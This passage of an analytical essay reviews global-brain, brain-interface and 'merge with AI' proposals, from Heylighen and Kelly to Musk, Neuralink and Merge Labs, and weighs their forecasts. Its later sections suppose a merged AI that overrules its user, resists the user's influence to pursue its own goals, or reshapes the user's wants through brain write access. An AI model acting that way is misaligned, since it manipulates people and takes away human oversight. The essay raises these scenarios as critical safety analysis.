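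That would still only find something a person had written. At a later stage, the web would search for patterns by itself. If it found that most mirror-licking dogs also had a particular nervous disease, it could infer that licking mirrors is a symptom, even if no vet had noticed. This is a clear version of the problem-solving claim, because the network would produce knowledge that none of its users had.

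Heylighen and Bollen wanted to include the users as well. The web would detect gaps in its knowledge, find the person most likely to fill each one and send them the question, so a thought might pass from one user to the web, to another user and back. They gave no deadline, saying only that the next few years would show whether their approach could overcome the technical hurdles. They thought it avoided a major obstacle in AI, having to supply an enormous number of common-sense facts, because millions of users would add the facts themselves. They were right that web users could be a source of knowledge, since language models later learned from text that people had put on the web.

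People would be slow components of a brain, however. Mayer-Kress and Barczys reported that a data packet's round trip from Urbana, Illinois, took 70 milliseconds to Berkeley, California, and 300 milliseconds to a site in Germany. They expected delays to approach the limit set by the speed of light, about 150 milliseconds for the whole globe, and to become comparable to those in the brain. But the person who receives a message may take ten minutes or longer to answer it. *Human Limits as Nodes*, a presentation slide on a University of Wisconsin site, adds that people can hold only one or two conversations at a time and know only about 200 others well. By comparison, a nerve cell in the cortex receives input from at least 10,000 others, according to Mayer-Kress and Barczys. The slide concludes that machines must be the largest nodes as a global brain grows.

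Mayer-Kress and Barczys argued that a few links per person might be enough. If everyone knows between ten and a hundred people, a chain of five to ten phone calls could reach the one person in the world who knows the answer to a question. This assumes that each person in the chain can guess whom to call next. Like Vinge's Usenet example, the chain can only find an answer that somebody already has.

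Heylighen and Bollen hoped to make the links between people and the web faster, first with portable devices and speech recognition and eventually with implants. A thought would pass from the brain to the web, develop there and return "in a much enriched form", with no real border between inside and outside. In that version, the network route depends on brain interfaces succeeding. Their rules for learning from clicks avoid this weakness, since readers can train the web without exchanging a word.

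### A network that acts as one

The biophysicist Gregory Stock thought the larger being already existed. In *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, a review of Stock's book *Metaman* (1993), Moravec says Stock argued that transport and communication had bound human activity into a single organism over the previous century. Metaman's memory consists of minds, libraries and data banks, and its nerves are flows of passengers, mail and electronic messages. Its consciousness might be the mass media, which can quickly focus the world's attention on one issue. Metaman acts through countless market, political and technical decisions, mostly without anyone intending the overall result. Stock called it "a being in itself", a claim more about agency than experience.

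Stock believed the organism already existed, so he did not need to predict when it would appear. Moravec agreed with most of Stock's book but found him timid about long-term predictions. He also thought Stock greatly overstated the importance of human beings, who he believed would not remain competitive parts of the organism for long.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (1999), in *Wild Computing*, expected the internet to become a largely autonomous intelligent system, with the first phase perhaps five to twenty years away, so by 2019 at the latest. In that phase, a global Web mind would exist separately from people, who would talk to it through their computers. In the second, most or all of humanity would be drawn into the Web mind. Goertzel's company was developing Webmind, software meant to run across the internal networks of many organisations. Goertzel (2001), in *Creating Internet Intelligence*,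 repeated the forecast of a combined human and digital mind, but added the words "gradually" and "eventually".

Goertzel's first phase is a forecast about AI, because a separate artificial mind arrives before people join it. Schneider (2024) uses the same order. She begins with AI systems that become "hyperintelligent" and have an extensive presence on the internet, and concludes that people "wired in" to them become part of a global brain.

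Kelly's forecasts combined all three meanings of waking up. His 2005 essay predicted that by 2015 the Machine would remove spam and viruses by itself, and that many people cut off from it would feel as if they had had a lobotomy. He thought people were already teaching the Machine what they considered important with every click, much as in Bollen and Heylighen's frequency rule, and how to name images with every caption on the photo-sharing site Flickr. He also reported that the computer scientist Danny Hillis now expected the first real AI to emerge from the Machine rather than from a stand-alone supercomputer. The summary line of a newspaper version, *Unto us the Machine is born* (Kelly, 2005), predicts a globe-spanning "artificial consciousness" by 2015, a much stronger claim than the essay makes.

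Three years later, Kelly (2008) tried to make the idea falsifiable in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*. He distinguished four stages, in which the network is first manufactured, then autonomous, then smart and finally conscious, and he guessed that it was entering the smart stage. His evidence was that Google had learned to spell from people who could spell, and that the big internet companies, taken together, behaved like a clever animal, seeking cheap energy, money and talented people.

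Companies did all of that before the internet, because their managers wanted to. Evidence for a single agent would have to be coordinated behaviour that no company or government had chosen. Kelly's predictions for the smart stage don't include such behaviour. He expected the network to learn more languages, handle more money and become harder to turn off, all of which ordinary business growth would also produce. His prediction for the conscious stage is bolder, since the network would have to develop a map of itself that controlled its behaviour. He mentioned one possible early sign of awareness, a 2002 study's finding that about 5 per cent of malformed data packets came from neither known bugs nor attackers. Unexplained errors are common in any large computer system, so this is very weak evidence.

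The main objection to a single agent is that people on the internet have no common goal. Spammers and the people who delete spam, for example, use the same network for opposite purposes. Heylighen and Bollen called the integration of individuals the most controversial part of their model. They replied that knowledge, unlike food or land, doesn't run out when people share it, so everyone gains by adding to the common store. The network might also admit only those who contribute something in return. Inventors want to charge for what they know, but tiny payments from many users might satisfy them. Heylighen and Bollen saw huge obstacles to merging people's values into a "global good" and declined to predict whether it would happen.

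Their reply explains why people might contribute to the network, but not why they would come to want the same things. People with opposing goals can use the same information. This objection is weaker against the problem-solving claim, because a group needs to agree only on the problem it is trying to solve.

### Bostrom on networks and organisations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included networks and organisations among the possible routes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he thought a large connected system of people might become superintelligent, and he named the whole internet as a candidate. He expected the gains to come from better communication channels, better-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of pooling information. Any of these could make a group better at solving problems without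 making it conscious.

Bostrom's version has no threshold or deadline. Networks and organisations were already improving gradually, and according to the summary, he thinks most routes probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually. This forecast is more believable than Russell's or Kelly's but harder to test, because gradual improvement can continue for centuries without producing anything that far exceeds the best human minds.

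Readers discussing the summary disagreed about how far organisations could still improve. One argued that only digital minds had a realistic chance of becoming much more intelligent than anything that exists now. Another answered that a team of people with steadily improving AI has no upper limit. When someone objected that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI, the second reader agreed, but said the AI's abilities would never be used without human initiative.

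## The case that brain interfaces are too slow to matter

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged that brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) probably wouldn't make anyone superintelligent, though he thought a network of people might become so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had argued a few years earlier that people would probably build AI before they could radically upgrade a human brain. As a summary of both men's doubts, "too slow" could mean several things.

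Suppose a company promises lawyers an implant that supplies any past case on demand. AI systems might take over legal research before regulators approve the surgery. The implant might deliver a judgment more slowly than a lawyer can read it on a screen. Or it might deliver the judgment in a millisecond, but the lawyer would still need all afternoon to work out what it means for the client. Each of these failures corresponds to a different claim about BCIs, and each claim leads to a different prediction.

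| Claim | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow to arrive | AI surpasses the best human minds before implants make healthy people much more capable | Healthy people with implants outperform the best unaided minds while AI still can't |
| Too slow a channel | Healthy users get less information through an implant than through their eyes, hands and voice | An implant carries more useful bits per second than a screen, a keyboard or speech |
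| Pointless even if fast | People with a much faster link solve problems hardly any better | Problem-solving keeps improving as the bit rate rises |

One of these claims can be false even if the others are true. An implant that was faster than a keyboard would refute the claim about the channel, but it would not show that its user thought any better. If governments halted AI research for fifty years, the claim about dates might be false, but a fast link could still be pointless.

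### Surgery for patients and for healthy people

Bostrom started with the medical risks. Electrodes in the brain can cause infection or bleeding, move out of place, and impair thinking. He cited a study of Parkinson's patients in which those with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Patients may accept such risks for relief from severe symptoms, but a healthy volunteer would need to expect a very large benefit, especially since the losses were in the kind of ability an enhancement is supposed to improve.

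The Parkinson's study is an imperfect guide to BCIs in general because its implants stimulate structures deep in the brain, and a device that rests on the surface is less invasive. A reader made this point soon after the book came out, but admitted that staying on the surface massively reduces what the device can do.

Bostrom also thought enhancement would be far harder than therapy. An implant that lets a paralysed person type ten words a minute may transform their life, but a healthy typist would find it a nuisance because they can already type faster by hand.

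Several readers replied that therapy would lead to enhancement. Patients would buy the first devices, the income would pay for smaller electrodes and safer operations, and it would become harder to tell the two uses apart, as has already happened with drugs for attention disorders. One reader pointed out that private industry performed 70.5 per cent of American research and development in 2009, so a technology with paying customers has a large advantage. Commenters made the same argument nine years later on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post in which the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb urged more work on BCIs as a way of surviving AI.

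This is a good answer to the argument from surgical risk, since surgeons and manufacturers usually make an operation safer when many patients want it. It is a weaker answer to the argument that enhancement is harder, because a company can serve every paralysed customer without ever making a device that works better than a healthy hand. Another participant in the 2023 discussion had begun a neuroscience PhD to work on enhancement, and found that academic institutions put many obstacles in the way of research that aims to raise people above normal instead of curing disease. This person's estimate of the time needed for substantial enhancement rose from 15–30 years to 50–75 years. This is one student's experience, but it suggests that money for treatment may not go on to fund enhancement.

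### What eyes and hands already do

Bostrom argued that a computer outside the body could give a healthy person most of the benefits of an implant, more safely and cheaply. He put the capacity of the retina at nearly 10 million bits per second, ten times Vinge's figure for a connection to the optic nerve. The retina also has the visual cortex to interpret its signals, while Vinge's proposed new channel would have lacked brain tissue of that kind.

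Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same argument in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say people who imagine pumping the internet straight into the brain overlook that screens already do this. An implant could load knowledge faster than reading only if it connected in just the right way with the user's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills.

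One reader of Bostrom objected that vision is a poor way of sending text. The reader argued that a much narrower channel could carry questions and answers, particularly if software predicted what the user would want next and fetched it in advance. That may be true, but most of the benefit would come from the software, which could show its answers on a screen.

A better reply is that Bostrom's figure covers only one direction. People take in information through their eyes far faster than they can give it out through their fingers and voices, which the same discussion put at a few bits per second. If output is the bottleneck, engineers should improve it first, and the retina's capacity is no argument against trying. Yudkowsky and Soares did consider output, but thought keyboards, mice, joysticks and steering wheels would be hard, though not impossible, to beat, and that devices which let paralysed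 people type were still a long way from doing so. Comparing the bit rates of these devices with those of ordinary controls can settle the disagreement.

The gain from faster output is harder to estimate for a healthy person. In a 2014 discussion, one reader imagined Kasparov, who was said to consider about three moves a second, working with a chess program. Entering each idea by hand would take him several seconds, whereas an implant could send him a preliminary check within milliseconds. Another reader guessed that an implant would make very little difference in ordinary chess but would help somewhat in bullet chess, where each player has less than three minutes for the whole game.

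That guess is sensible, because a faster output link can save only the time people now spend on output. An engineer who types for one hour of a ten-hour day would save at most that hour if typing became instantaneous. The gain would be larger if slow output also discouraged people from trying things, as Licklider believed clerical work had discouraged him. But it would have to be far larger to produce a superhuman mind.

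### A faster link to the same brain

Bostrom's most far-reaching argument is that even if engineers found an easy way to send far more data into the brain, this would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless they also upgraded all the neural machinery that makes sense of the data. That machinery is almost the whole brain, so they would need a "whole brain prosthesis", which he regarded as another name for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Anyone who had AGI could run it on a computer outside the body and avoid the surgery.

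Reading illustrates the first half of the argument. Even if the eyes needed a million bits to send an image of a printed page, at Bostrom's rate they could deliver ten pages a second. Most people read about one page a minute, so an implant that delivered a hundred pages a second would leave their reading speed much the same. In his *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Carl Shulman (2023), a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, also thought the bottleneck lay more in the speed of human thinking than in communication. He thought an AI that was trying to help would understand people very well through speech anyway.

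The second half depends on the words "almost all". If the whole brain makes thinking slow, then Bostrom is right that only a replacement will do. But one bottleneck, such as the small number of items a person can keep in mind at once, might slow the rest, and then a limited device could help a great deal. A reader made a related point in 2014, that engineers would for a time be able to imitate some parts of the brain but not others, and that during this time a hybrid of brain and machine would outperform either alone. Bostrom's argument barely allows for such a period and gives no evidence that it would be short.

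*Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) proposes avoiding the problem of useless input in another way, by connecting the brain to itself. Surgeons would install electrodes at several sites in the cortex so that distant groups of nerve cells could exchange signals directly. The brain would have no extra data from outside to process. But the proposal answers only this argument. It still requires surgery on a healthy person, and someone would have to know which connections make a brain think better.

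Some enthusiasts hope to skip learning by copying knowledge from one brain to another. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought this infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way, without a standard format. Two computers can exchange a file because engineers agreed in advance on what the bits mean. But different people's brains use different patterns of nerve cell activity to think about dogs, so copying a pattern from one brain to another would probably produce noise. People instead put their thoughts into words, which is slow but works even between strangers because the listener's brain turns the words into its own format.

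Yudkowsky and Soares made a weaker claim, that scientists are still far from decoding the "data format" of thought and experience. Research might solve that problem, but if Bostrom is also right, researchers would have to repeat much of the work for every user. One of Bostrom's readers replied that software could learn each brain's wiring over a period of tuning. Decoders already do something like this for movement and speech. The reader argued only that downloading thoughts was possible, and still expected AI to arrive first.

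Progress on the format of thought might even speed up AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares worried that half-understood results would inspire AI researchers before biologists could finish their work. Bostrom has likewise argued that enhancing people would lead machines to overtake them sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science.

### Would AI come first?

Yudkowsky's argument about dates is easy to overstate, partly because it exists in two versions. In a draft of his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2008) gave a whole section to AI and human enhancement. He took a deliberately extreme case in which engineers scan a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then upgrade it until it is superintelligent. He argued that such a project would need more than AI does at every step:

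- A faithful simulation of a brain needs far more computing power than the brain itself has, because it has to reproduce every biological detail that affects thinking.
- Anyone able to scan a brain that finely would already have had detailed pictures of its circuits for years, and researchers would have been learning from them.
- Upgrading the scan requires an excellent understanding of how the brain's functions contribute to intelligence.
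- Evolution didn't design the brain for modification, and a change in the balance of its chemical messengers can be enough to trigger schizophrenia.

Yudkowsky thought somebody could build an AI with only part of that knowledge and equipment. He compared the upgrade to enlarging a living bird until it matched a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build the 747 and then have it upgrade the bird.

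A BCI needs neither a complete scan nor a simulation, so the first two points don't apply to it. The other two apply to any implant meant to change how its user thinks, but not to one that only moves a cursor.

Yudkowsky also argued that raising an average person to an IQ of 140 would not help with threats to human survival, because people that clever already exist and it might be cheaper to find and employ one. In his view, enhancement would add something new only if it produced a sane mind beyond the existing human range.

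He was much less sure about the general comparison. In the draft, he wrote that he did not "assign strong confidence" to the view that Friendly AI, his term for AI with reliably benevolent goals, is easier or safer than human augmentation. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* without that section. Only a short passage remains, in which he says that success in enhancing human intelligence would make Friendly AI easier, but that augmentation is "not necessarily safer, or easier", and that people may be unable to reverse the order in which the two technologies naturally arrive. The argument that upgrading brains is harder than building new minds therefore appears only in the draft, where it is limited to the extreme case.

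He was more definite about timing. He had considered both fields at the start of his career and chosen AI, mainly because he didn't expect powerful enhancement to arrive in time to matter. He feared that biology would take too long, that regulators would refuse to approve human experiments, and that augmented people would still need years to learn their subjects, as geniuses do now. He said he would be pleasantly surprised to be wrong.

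In a 2023 post, McCaleb guessed that upgrading people would take about 15 years, or until 2038, with very large error bars. He expected AGI in three or four years, in 2026 or 2027, and expected humans to lose control two or three years after that. That would leave about six years, or until 2029. His date for AGI is close to the AI Futures Project's forecast.

Some of McCaleb's readers thought 15 years was far too optimistic. One gave it essentially no chance, reasoning that even a method that already worked on chimpanzees would need about that long for adaptation, ethical review and human trials. Shulman expected large gains to be difficult in adults, because much of the variation in human ability comes from early brain development. The same difficulty led Vinge to propose experiments on embryos. McCaleb hoped to shorten the wait, and the first method he listed was using AI to help with the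 science. But if developing implants requires advanced AI, they can hardly be how superintelligence first arises.

Yudkowsky and Soares compared the race with AI to building a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car. An engineer could do it in principle, but nobody could have done it with the technology of 1908, when the Model T Ford went on sale, even with a head start of up to twenty years. They also doubted that augmented people could keep up later. If a person could download experiences and control ten computers by thought, an AI might do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

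Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gives a physical reason to expect such a gap. The fastest nerve cells fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, a two-millionth of the speed of light. An implant doesn't speed up the nerve cells, but Yudkowsky concluded that physics would allow a brain-like computer to run a million times faster than a brain, so it could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

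Yudkowsky and Soares still want humanity to pursue augmentation, and they called work on BCIs "a good path" though "not a competitive path". Their case for it depends on stopping AI research first, so that smarter people have time to find a way out. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) likewise reports that Yudkowsky sees human intelligence amplification as a main way to avoid extinction, perhaps the main one, provided that someone has delayed AGI for a while. With such a delay, it would matter much less that augmentation arrives late.

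The hope that a hybrid of human and AI could outperform either alone is most relevant to timing, because BCIs might then matter while AI is still weak. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion compared such a hybrid to a soldier on horseback, who had a large military advantage over a soldier on foot. The example is good evidence for partnership but evidence against the need for implants, since reins and training were enough to join horse and rider.

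A commenter on McCaleb's post suggested that each field of work might go through three stages, in which people outperform AI, then people with AI outperform AI alone, and finally AI does best without people. A BCI could help produce superintelligence during the middle stage, but only if it arrived in time and made the team much better than a keyboard and screen would. Shulman thought enhanced people could keep up with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months. AI developers would keep improving the machine half of the team while the human half stayed much the same, until the combination was basically an AI system.

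## The case for merging with AI, and whether it would make people safer

The founders of several neural technology companies agree that AI will surpass unaided people, perhaps soon, and conclude that people should join with it. People in Silicon Valley call this proposal "the merge", and it covers anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. Its supporters care less about which route reaches superintelligence first than about what happens to people afterwards. They argue that humans who are part of a superintelligent system will be safer than humans outside it.

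### From Hawking to Musk

The physicist Stephen Hawking made an early version of this argument in September 2001, in an interview with the German magazine Focus. Several newspapers reported that he wanted people to change their DNA to keep ahead of computers. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) gives the wording Hawking supplied, which puts less emphasis on genetic engineering. He pointed out that a genetic change takes about 18 years to show its effect in a person, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. By the time the first modified children grew up, twelve doublings would have made computers about 4,000 times as powerful. He therefore called for direct connections between brains and computers, so that computers could add to human intelligence.

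The Independent described the same proposal as a way to keep computers as "tools under human control". But a computer can add to a person's intelligence without staying under that person's control. A calculator does both because it has no aims of its own, whereas Hawking was worried about computers that might "develop intelligence, and take over". His growth rates are a reason people might want to connect to such a machine, but not a reason to expect it to obey them.

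The inventor Ray Kurzweil had recommended such connections for years. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, called Hawking's view of accelerating machine intelligence "essentially on target". He later predicted that in the 2030s microscopic robots would link the human cortex to computers in the cloud. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup whose users would inhale nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate nerve cells. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that Kurzweil wants to merge the smartphone with the brain because he thinks external devices slow people's access to AI. Subsense has raised $27 million, is still experimenting on mice, and showed guests a non-working mock-up of the cap.

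Elon Musk told a technology conference in 2016 that people would need brain implants to keep up with AI, according to Fortune (2017). He founded the implant company Neuralink the same year. He gave the full argument to Tim Urban, who published it on his blog, Wait But Why, in April 2017 as *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*.

Musk considers people with phones cyborgs already, because they can look up almost any fact and talk to almost anyone. He thinks the slow connection between person and device holds them back, especially on the output side, which became slower when people went from typing with ten fingers to typing with two thumbs. If the connection stays that slow, he expects that AI will "just go by itself". With a far faster one, he thinks AI could become a third layer of the mind, added to the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotions and drives, and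 the cortex. In Urban's explanation, people would experience their AI's ideas as their own, just as they say "I'm hungry" and not "my limbic system is hungry".

Musk worried about two dangers. One was that a small group would monopolise AI. He hoped to prevent this by giving an AI extension to everyone who wanted one, so that billions of merged people would make decisions collectively and keep each other in check. The other was that AI itself would turn on people. He thought this was more likely the more separate AI was from them. He said that people who didn't merge would end up useless or like a pet, and added that "a house cat's a good outcome".

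Bryan Johnson, who made his fortune from a payments company, also wanted human and artificial intelligence to develop together, and in 2016 he put $100 million of his own money into a company called Kernel. Kernel began with an implant meant to restore memory, then switched to a helmet that measures brain activity from outside the head. The helmet may be useful to neuroscientists, but it doesn't connect the wearer's brain to an AI.

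Sam Altman, who had founded OpenAI with Musk and others, took a much looser view of what counts as merging. In *The Merge* (2017), he wrote that the process had begun a few years earlier, with phones that tell people what to do and social media feeds that determine how they feel. He thought it could continue with electrodes in the brain, or with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He reported that most guesses for the date of the merge fell between 2025 and 2075, and called merging "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, while members of a single team might care about one another.

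If using a phone counts as merging, the merge has already started. But close contact doesn't make two species act in each other's interests, since farmers spend all day with their cattle and still send them to slaughter.

### What the companies said they would build

In 2017 Musk hoped to bring a product for severe brain injuries to market in about four years. He thought healthy people could be using implants in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for patients. Others Urban consulted were more cautious, including the novelist Ramez Naam, who thought it might take 50 years before people got implants for reasons other than disability. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* predicted that Musk would miss his date for healthy users.

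Neuralink's team told Urban that an interface able to change the world might have to record a million neurons at once. The record then was about 500, and it had doubled every 7.4 years over the previous half-century. At that pace, the eleven doublings needed to reach a million would take about 80 years. If the number doubled every 18 months, as transistor counts on chips had, they would take 16 or 17 years. Musk's timetable therefore depended on either a sharp break with the trend or a much more modest device.

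Neuralink implanted its first patient on 28 January 2024, nearly seven years after Musk's forecast. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received an implant that lets him move a cursor by thought. Chang and Chen's *Neuralink implants BCI in 7 patients, unveils roadmap for whole brain interface* reports that seven people had implants by the summer of 2025, when the company published a roadmap to a whole-brain interface by 2028. Neuralink also told investors that it expected to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031.

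McGill's *2026 Annual Report* lists the roadmap's targets for channels, the separate electrodes that an implant can use. The number would rise from 1,024 to more than 3,000 by 2026, 10,000 by 2027 and 25,000 by 2028. It would double roughly every eight or nine months, far faster than the number of recorded neurons has doubled historically. One electrode can pick up more than one neuron, so the channel and neuron counts don't match exactly, but 25,000 channels would still be only a fortieth of a million.

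Musk also announced "high-volume" production for 2026 and a move to almost fully automated surgery, according to Medical Design Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants*. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* (2026) reported that an implant with three times the capability might be ready the same year. By November 2026 the company had just over 30 participants. That month American regulators allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant is still experimental and that the company didn't announce the trial's size or length. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them, may be eligible.

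These implants read from the brain, whereas Neuralink's second product, Blindsight, would write to it by turning camera images into electrical pulses in the visual cortex. According to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026), Musk said on 3 December 2026 that its first use in a person was imminent.

Altman has since co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. In describing its mission, the company proposes to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. Its scientists want to put proteins into neurons to make the cells' activity easier to detect with ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain. Its device might at first sit on the membrane around the brain and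 eventually outside the head.

The proteins would probably require a gene therapy, and no existing one could spread widely enough through the brain. A dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The ultrasound is also at an early stage. In June 2026 another company, Aleph, published what it believed was the most detailed image of blood vessels in a living human brain made with ultrasound through the skull (*Ultrasound imaging of the brain*, 2026). Aleph hopes to infer nerve activity from changes in blood flow, but imaging the vessels is still far from recording thoughts. Alex Blania, a co-founder of Merge Labs, expected the work to take "many years", and the founders set no date.

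They also emphasized conflict between species less than Altman had in 2017. Blania thought such a device was as important as AI with human-level breadth, because it would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents brain interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. These benefits may justify building the device, but they give no reason to expect that its users will control a superintelligence.

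A third company, Conduit, is trying to turn thoughts into text without surgery. Naomi Bashkansky, who left OpenAI to join Conduit in July 2026, explains in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026) that the company records people's brain activity while they do things such as writing, and trains a model to predict text with a similar meaning to what they wrote. Each tenfold increase in the hours of data improves the predictions by the same amount. She compares the current stage to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which wrote fluently but unreliably.

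Bashkansky imagines a morning in 2027 when she puts on a headband, glances at a confusing chart, and finds that an AI agent has relabelled it. She expects that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to take in encoded thoughts directly, including mental images that are hard to put into words. Conduit would by then be working on implants and ways to write to the brain. By 2035 her AI would feel like "a sixth sense and another limb". She calls these scenes optimistic but highly plausible.

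| Forecast | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: an implant on the market for severe brain injuries | About 2021 | Missed; Neuralink's implant is still experimental |
| Musk: healthy people can use implants | 2025 to 2027 | Early date missed; the late one falls in April 2027 |
| Musk: high-volume production and a move to almost fully automated surgery | 2026 | A few weeks left; just over 30 participants in November |
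| Neuralink: more than 3,000 channels | 2026 | A few weeks left |
| Bashkansky: everyday work with a thought-reading headband | 2027 | Open |
| Neuralink: a whole-brain interface with more than 25,000 channels | 2028 | Open |
| Bashkansky: AI models take in encoded thoughts directly | 2030 | Open |
| Neuralink: 20,000 new patients a year | 2031 | Open |
| Bashkansky: AI feels like part of the user | 2035 | Open |
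| Kurzweil: brains linked to the cloud | 2030s | Open |

Musk will almost certainly miss his date for healthy users too, since a trial for people with ALS that has only just received permission won't lead to implants being on general sale by April. Missing these dates doesn't show that merging is impossible, but it matters for Musk's plan because he said people shouldn't develop digital superintelligence "too far" before they could merge with it. If AI able to replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, it will come before even Neuralink's target date for a whole-brain interface.

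### Would a faster link let people keep up?

Musk argues that a faster brain-computer link would make people safer because it would let them keep up with AI, and people who kept up would stay in control. The first step assumes that slow output is what holds people back, which is doubtful but is accepted here for the sake of argument.

The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, points out that an interface multiplies a person's abilities by a fixed amount. If it makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Musk hoped to speed up output by many orders of magnitude, but even a thousandfold gain is only ten doublings, which machines would match in 15 years at the rate Hawking gave for computers. This estimate is generous to interfaces because it assumes that people who communicate a thousand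 times as fast also supervise a thousand times as well.

Urban raised a similar worry with Musk, that computers would still think vastly faster than people. Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct". That is a fair defence of merging as a way to gain time, but not as a way to keep people in control permanently, because the gap between people and computers can keep widening while the link improves.

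### Would people who keep up stay in control?

The second step depends on the AI part's goals. Musk means his comparison with the limbic system to be reassuring, since the cortex is more intelligent than the limbic system, yet much of its activity serves hunger, fear and desire. But the two grew together in one body and neither can survive without the other, whereas an AI in a data centre would keep running without its user.

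The cortex also overrules the limbic system quite often. Urban's example is a person whose limbic system produces a craving for a ninth sweet in a row, against the cortex's judgment. A merged AI might treat its user's considered decisions as the user treats that craving, as an impulse to overrule. Even if the AI were right about what was good for the user, the user would no longer be in charge.

An AI with different goals from its user would have a stronger reason to resist the user's influence, because a person who can change its plans might stop it from achieving those goals. niplav therefore argues that merging is safe only if the AI is already aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims people intended, or if it doesn't push a goal as far as it can. On this view, merging requires a solution to the alignment problem, which Musk wanted merging to solve.

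This argument is strongest against an AI that pursues a single goal relentlessly. A less single-minded AI might tolerate interference, but the link would not be the reason. Business partners and relatives have often harmed each other despite their close ties, which counts against Musk's view that separateness makes AI dangerous.

A two-way link is also dangerous because an AI that can write to the brain may be able to change what the user wants. People have some natural defence against manipulation through speech, because their ancestors long lived among others who tried to deceive them, but niplav doubts that the brain has any comparable defence against interference with its neurons. When Urban asked whether others would be able to read his thoughts, Musk replied that nothing would leave a person's head unless that person willed it, but this does not address writing to the brain. Urban worried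 that hackers might use write access to change someone's vote without the person noticing.

A device that only reads from the brain would not directly interfere with nerve cells, though an AI could still mislead its user through a screen, as it could without an implant. More importantly, the more ambitious versions of the merge require writing to the brain. Bashkansky wants to feel what her software is doing, and the AI in Musk's third layer has to put its ideas into the user's mind somehow.

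A machine can also gain influence over its user without writing signals to the brain. Conduit's decoder would combine a noisy brain signal with a prediction of what the user means, much as a navigation app combines a rough location with a map. In Bashkansky's scene from 2027, she is making coffee and briefly thinking about a lunch with a job candidate when her AI updates a chart she might want to show him. This is convenient, but she didn't ask for it. As such a system gets better at guessing, its user has less to decide and may find it harder to tell the system's guesses from their own decisions.

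Altman's evidence that the merge has begun supports the same conclusion. He cites phones that control people, feeds that shape their moods, and algorithms he found very hard to resist. If these are the early stages of a merge, they have given machines more control over people.

Competition creates a further problem even when every AI is obedient. Shulman expected the human half of a human-AI pair to fall behind within months of AGI, and employers would then have a reason to drop the human. If two investment firms have equally good AI systems but only one waits for a merged employee to understand and approve every trade, the other will usually trade sooner, and the first will feel pressure to stop waiting. niplav also expects the AI's concepts to become increasingly alien, so the employee would need time-consuming translations as well as a fast link. A law could require every firm to keep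 a person in charge, but then the law, rather than the merger, would be protecting human control, and it could do the same for people using keyboards.

Musk's best argument against a monopoly is that billions of people merged with AI would check one another. This assumes that they all get similar AI systems at about the same time. An owner who merged with a stronger system a year before everyone else would have the advantage Musk feared. Spreading AI widely also would not help if most of the systems had the same flaw, since a billion copies of a disobedient AI would not restrain each other on their owners' behalf.

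Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, raised a more basic objection in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He suggested that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. The sensible response would be to build a different kind of AI. An interface that used ultrasound or a headband would avoid the surgery, but people would still be altering themselves to suit a machine they had designed.

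Musk could reply that he had already tried warning people. He told Urban in 2015 that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI at all, and two years later said his warnings had clearly had no impact. He saw merging with AI as a fallback because people would not stop building it. Russell's objection is decisive only if developers can still be persuaded or compelled to build AI differently.

### What an interface might contribute to alignment

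An interface might make AI safer in more modest ways that don't require people to keep up with AI forever. One is to give AI better information about what people want. An AI could describe several possible outcomes to someone with an implant, measure how desirable that person found each one, and look for ways to bring about the favourites. In principle, this could convey far more detail than asking the person to click on the better of two answers.

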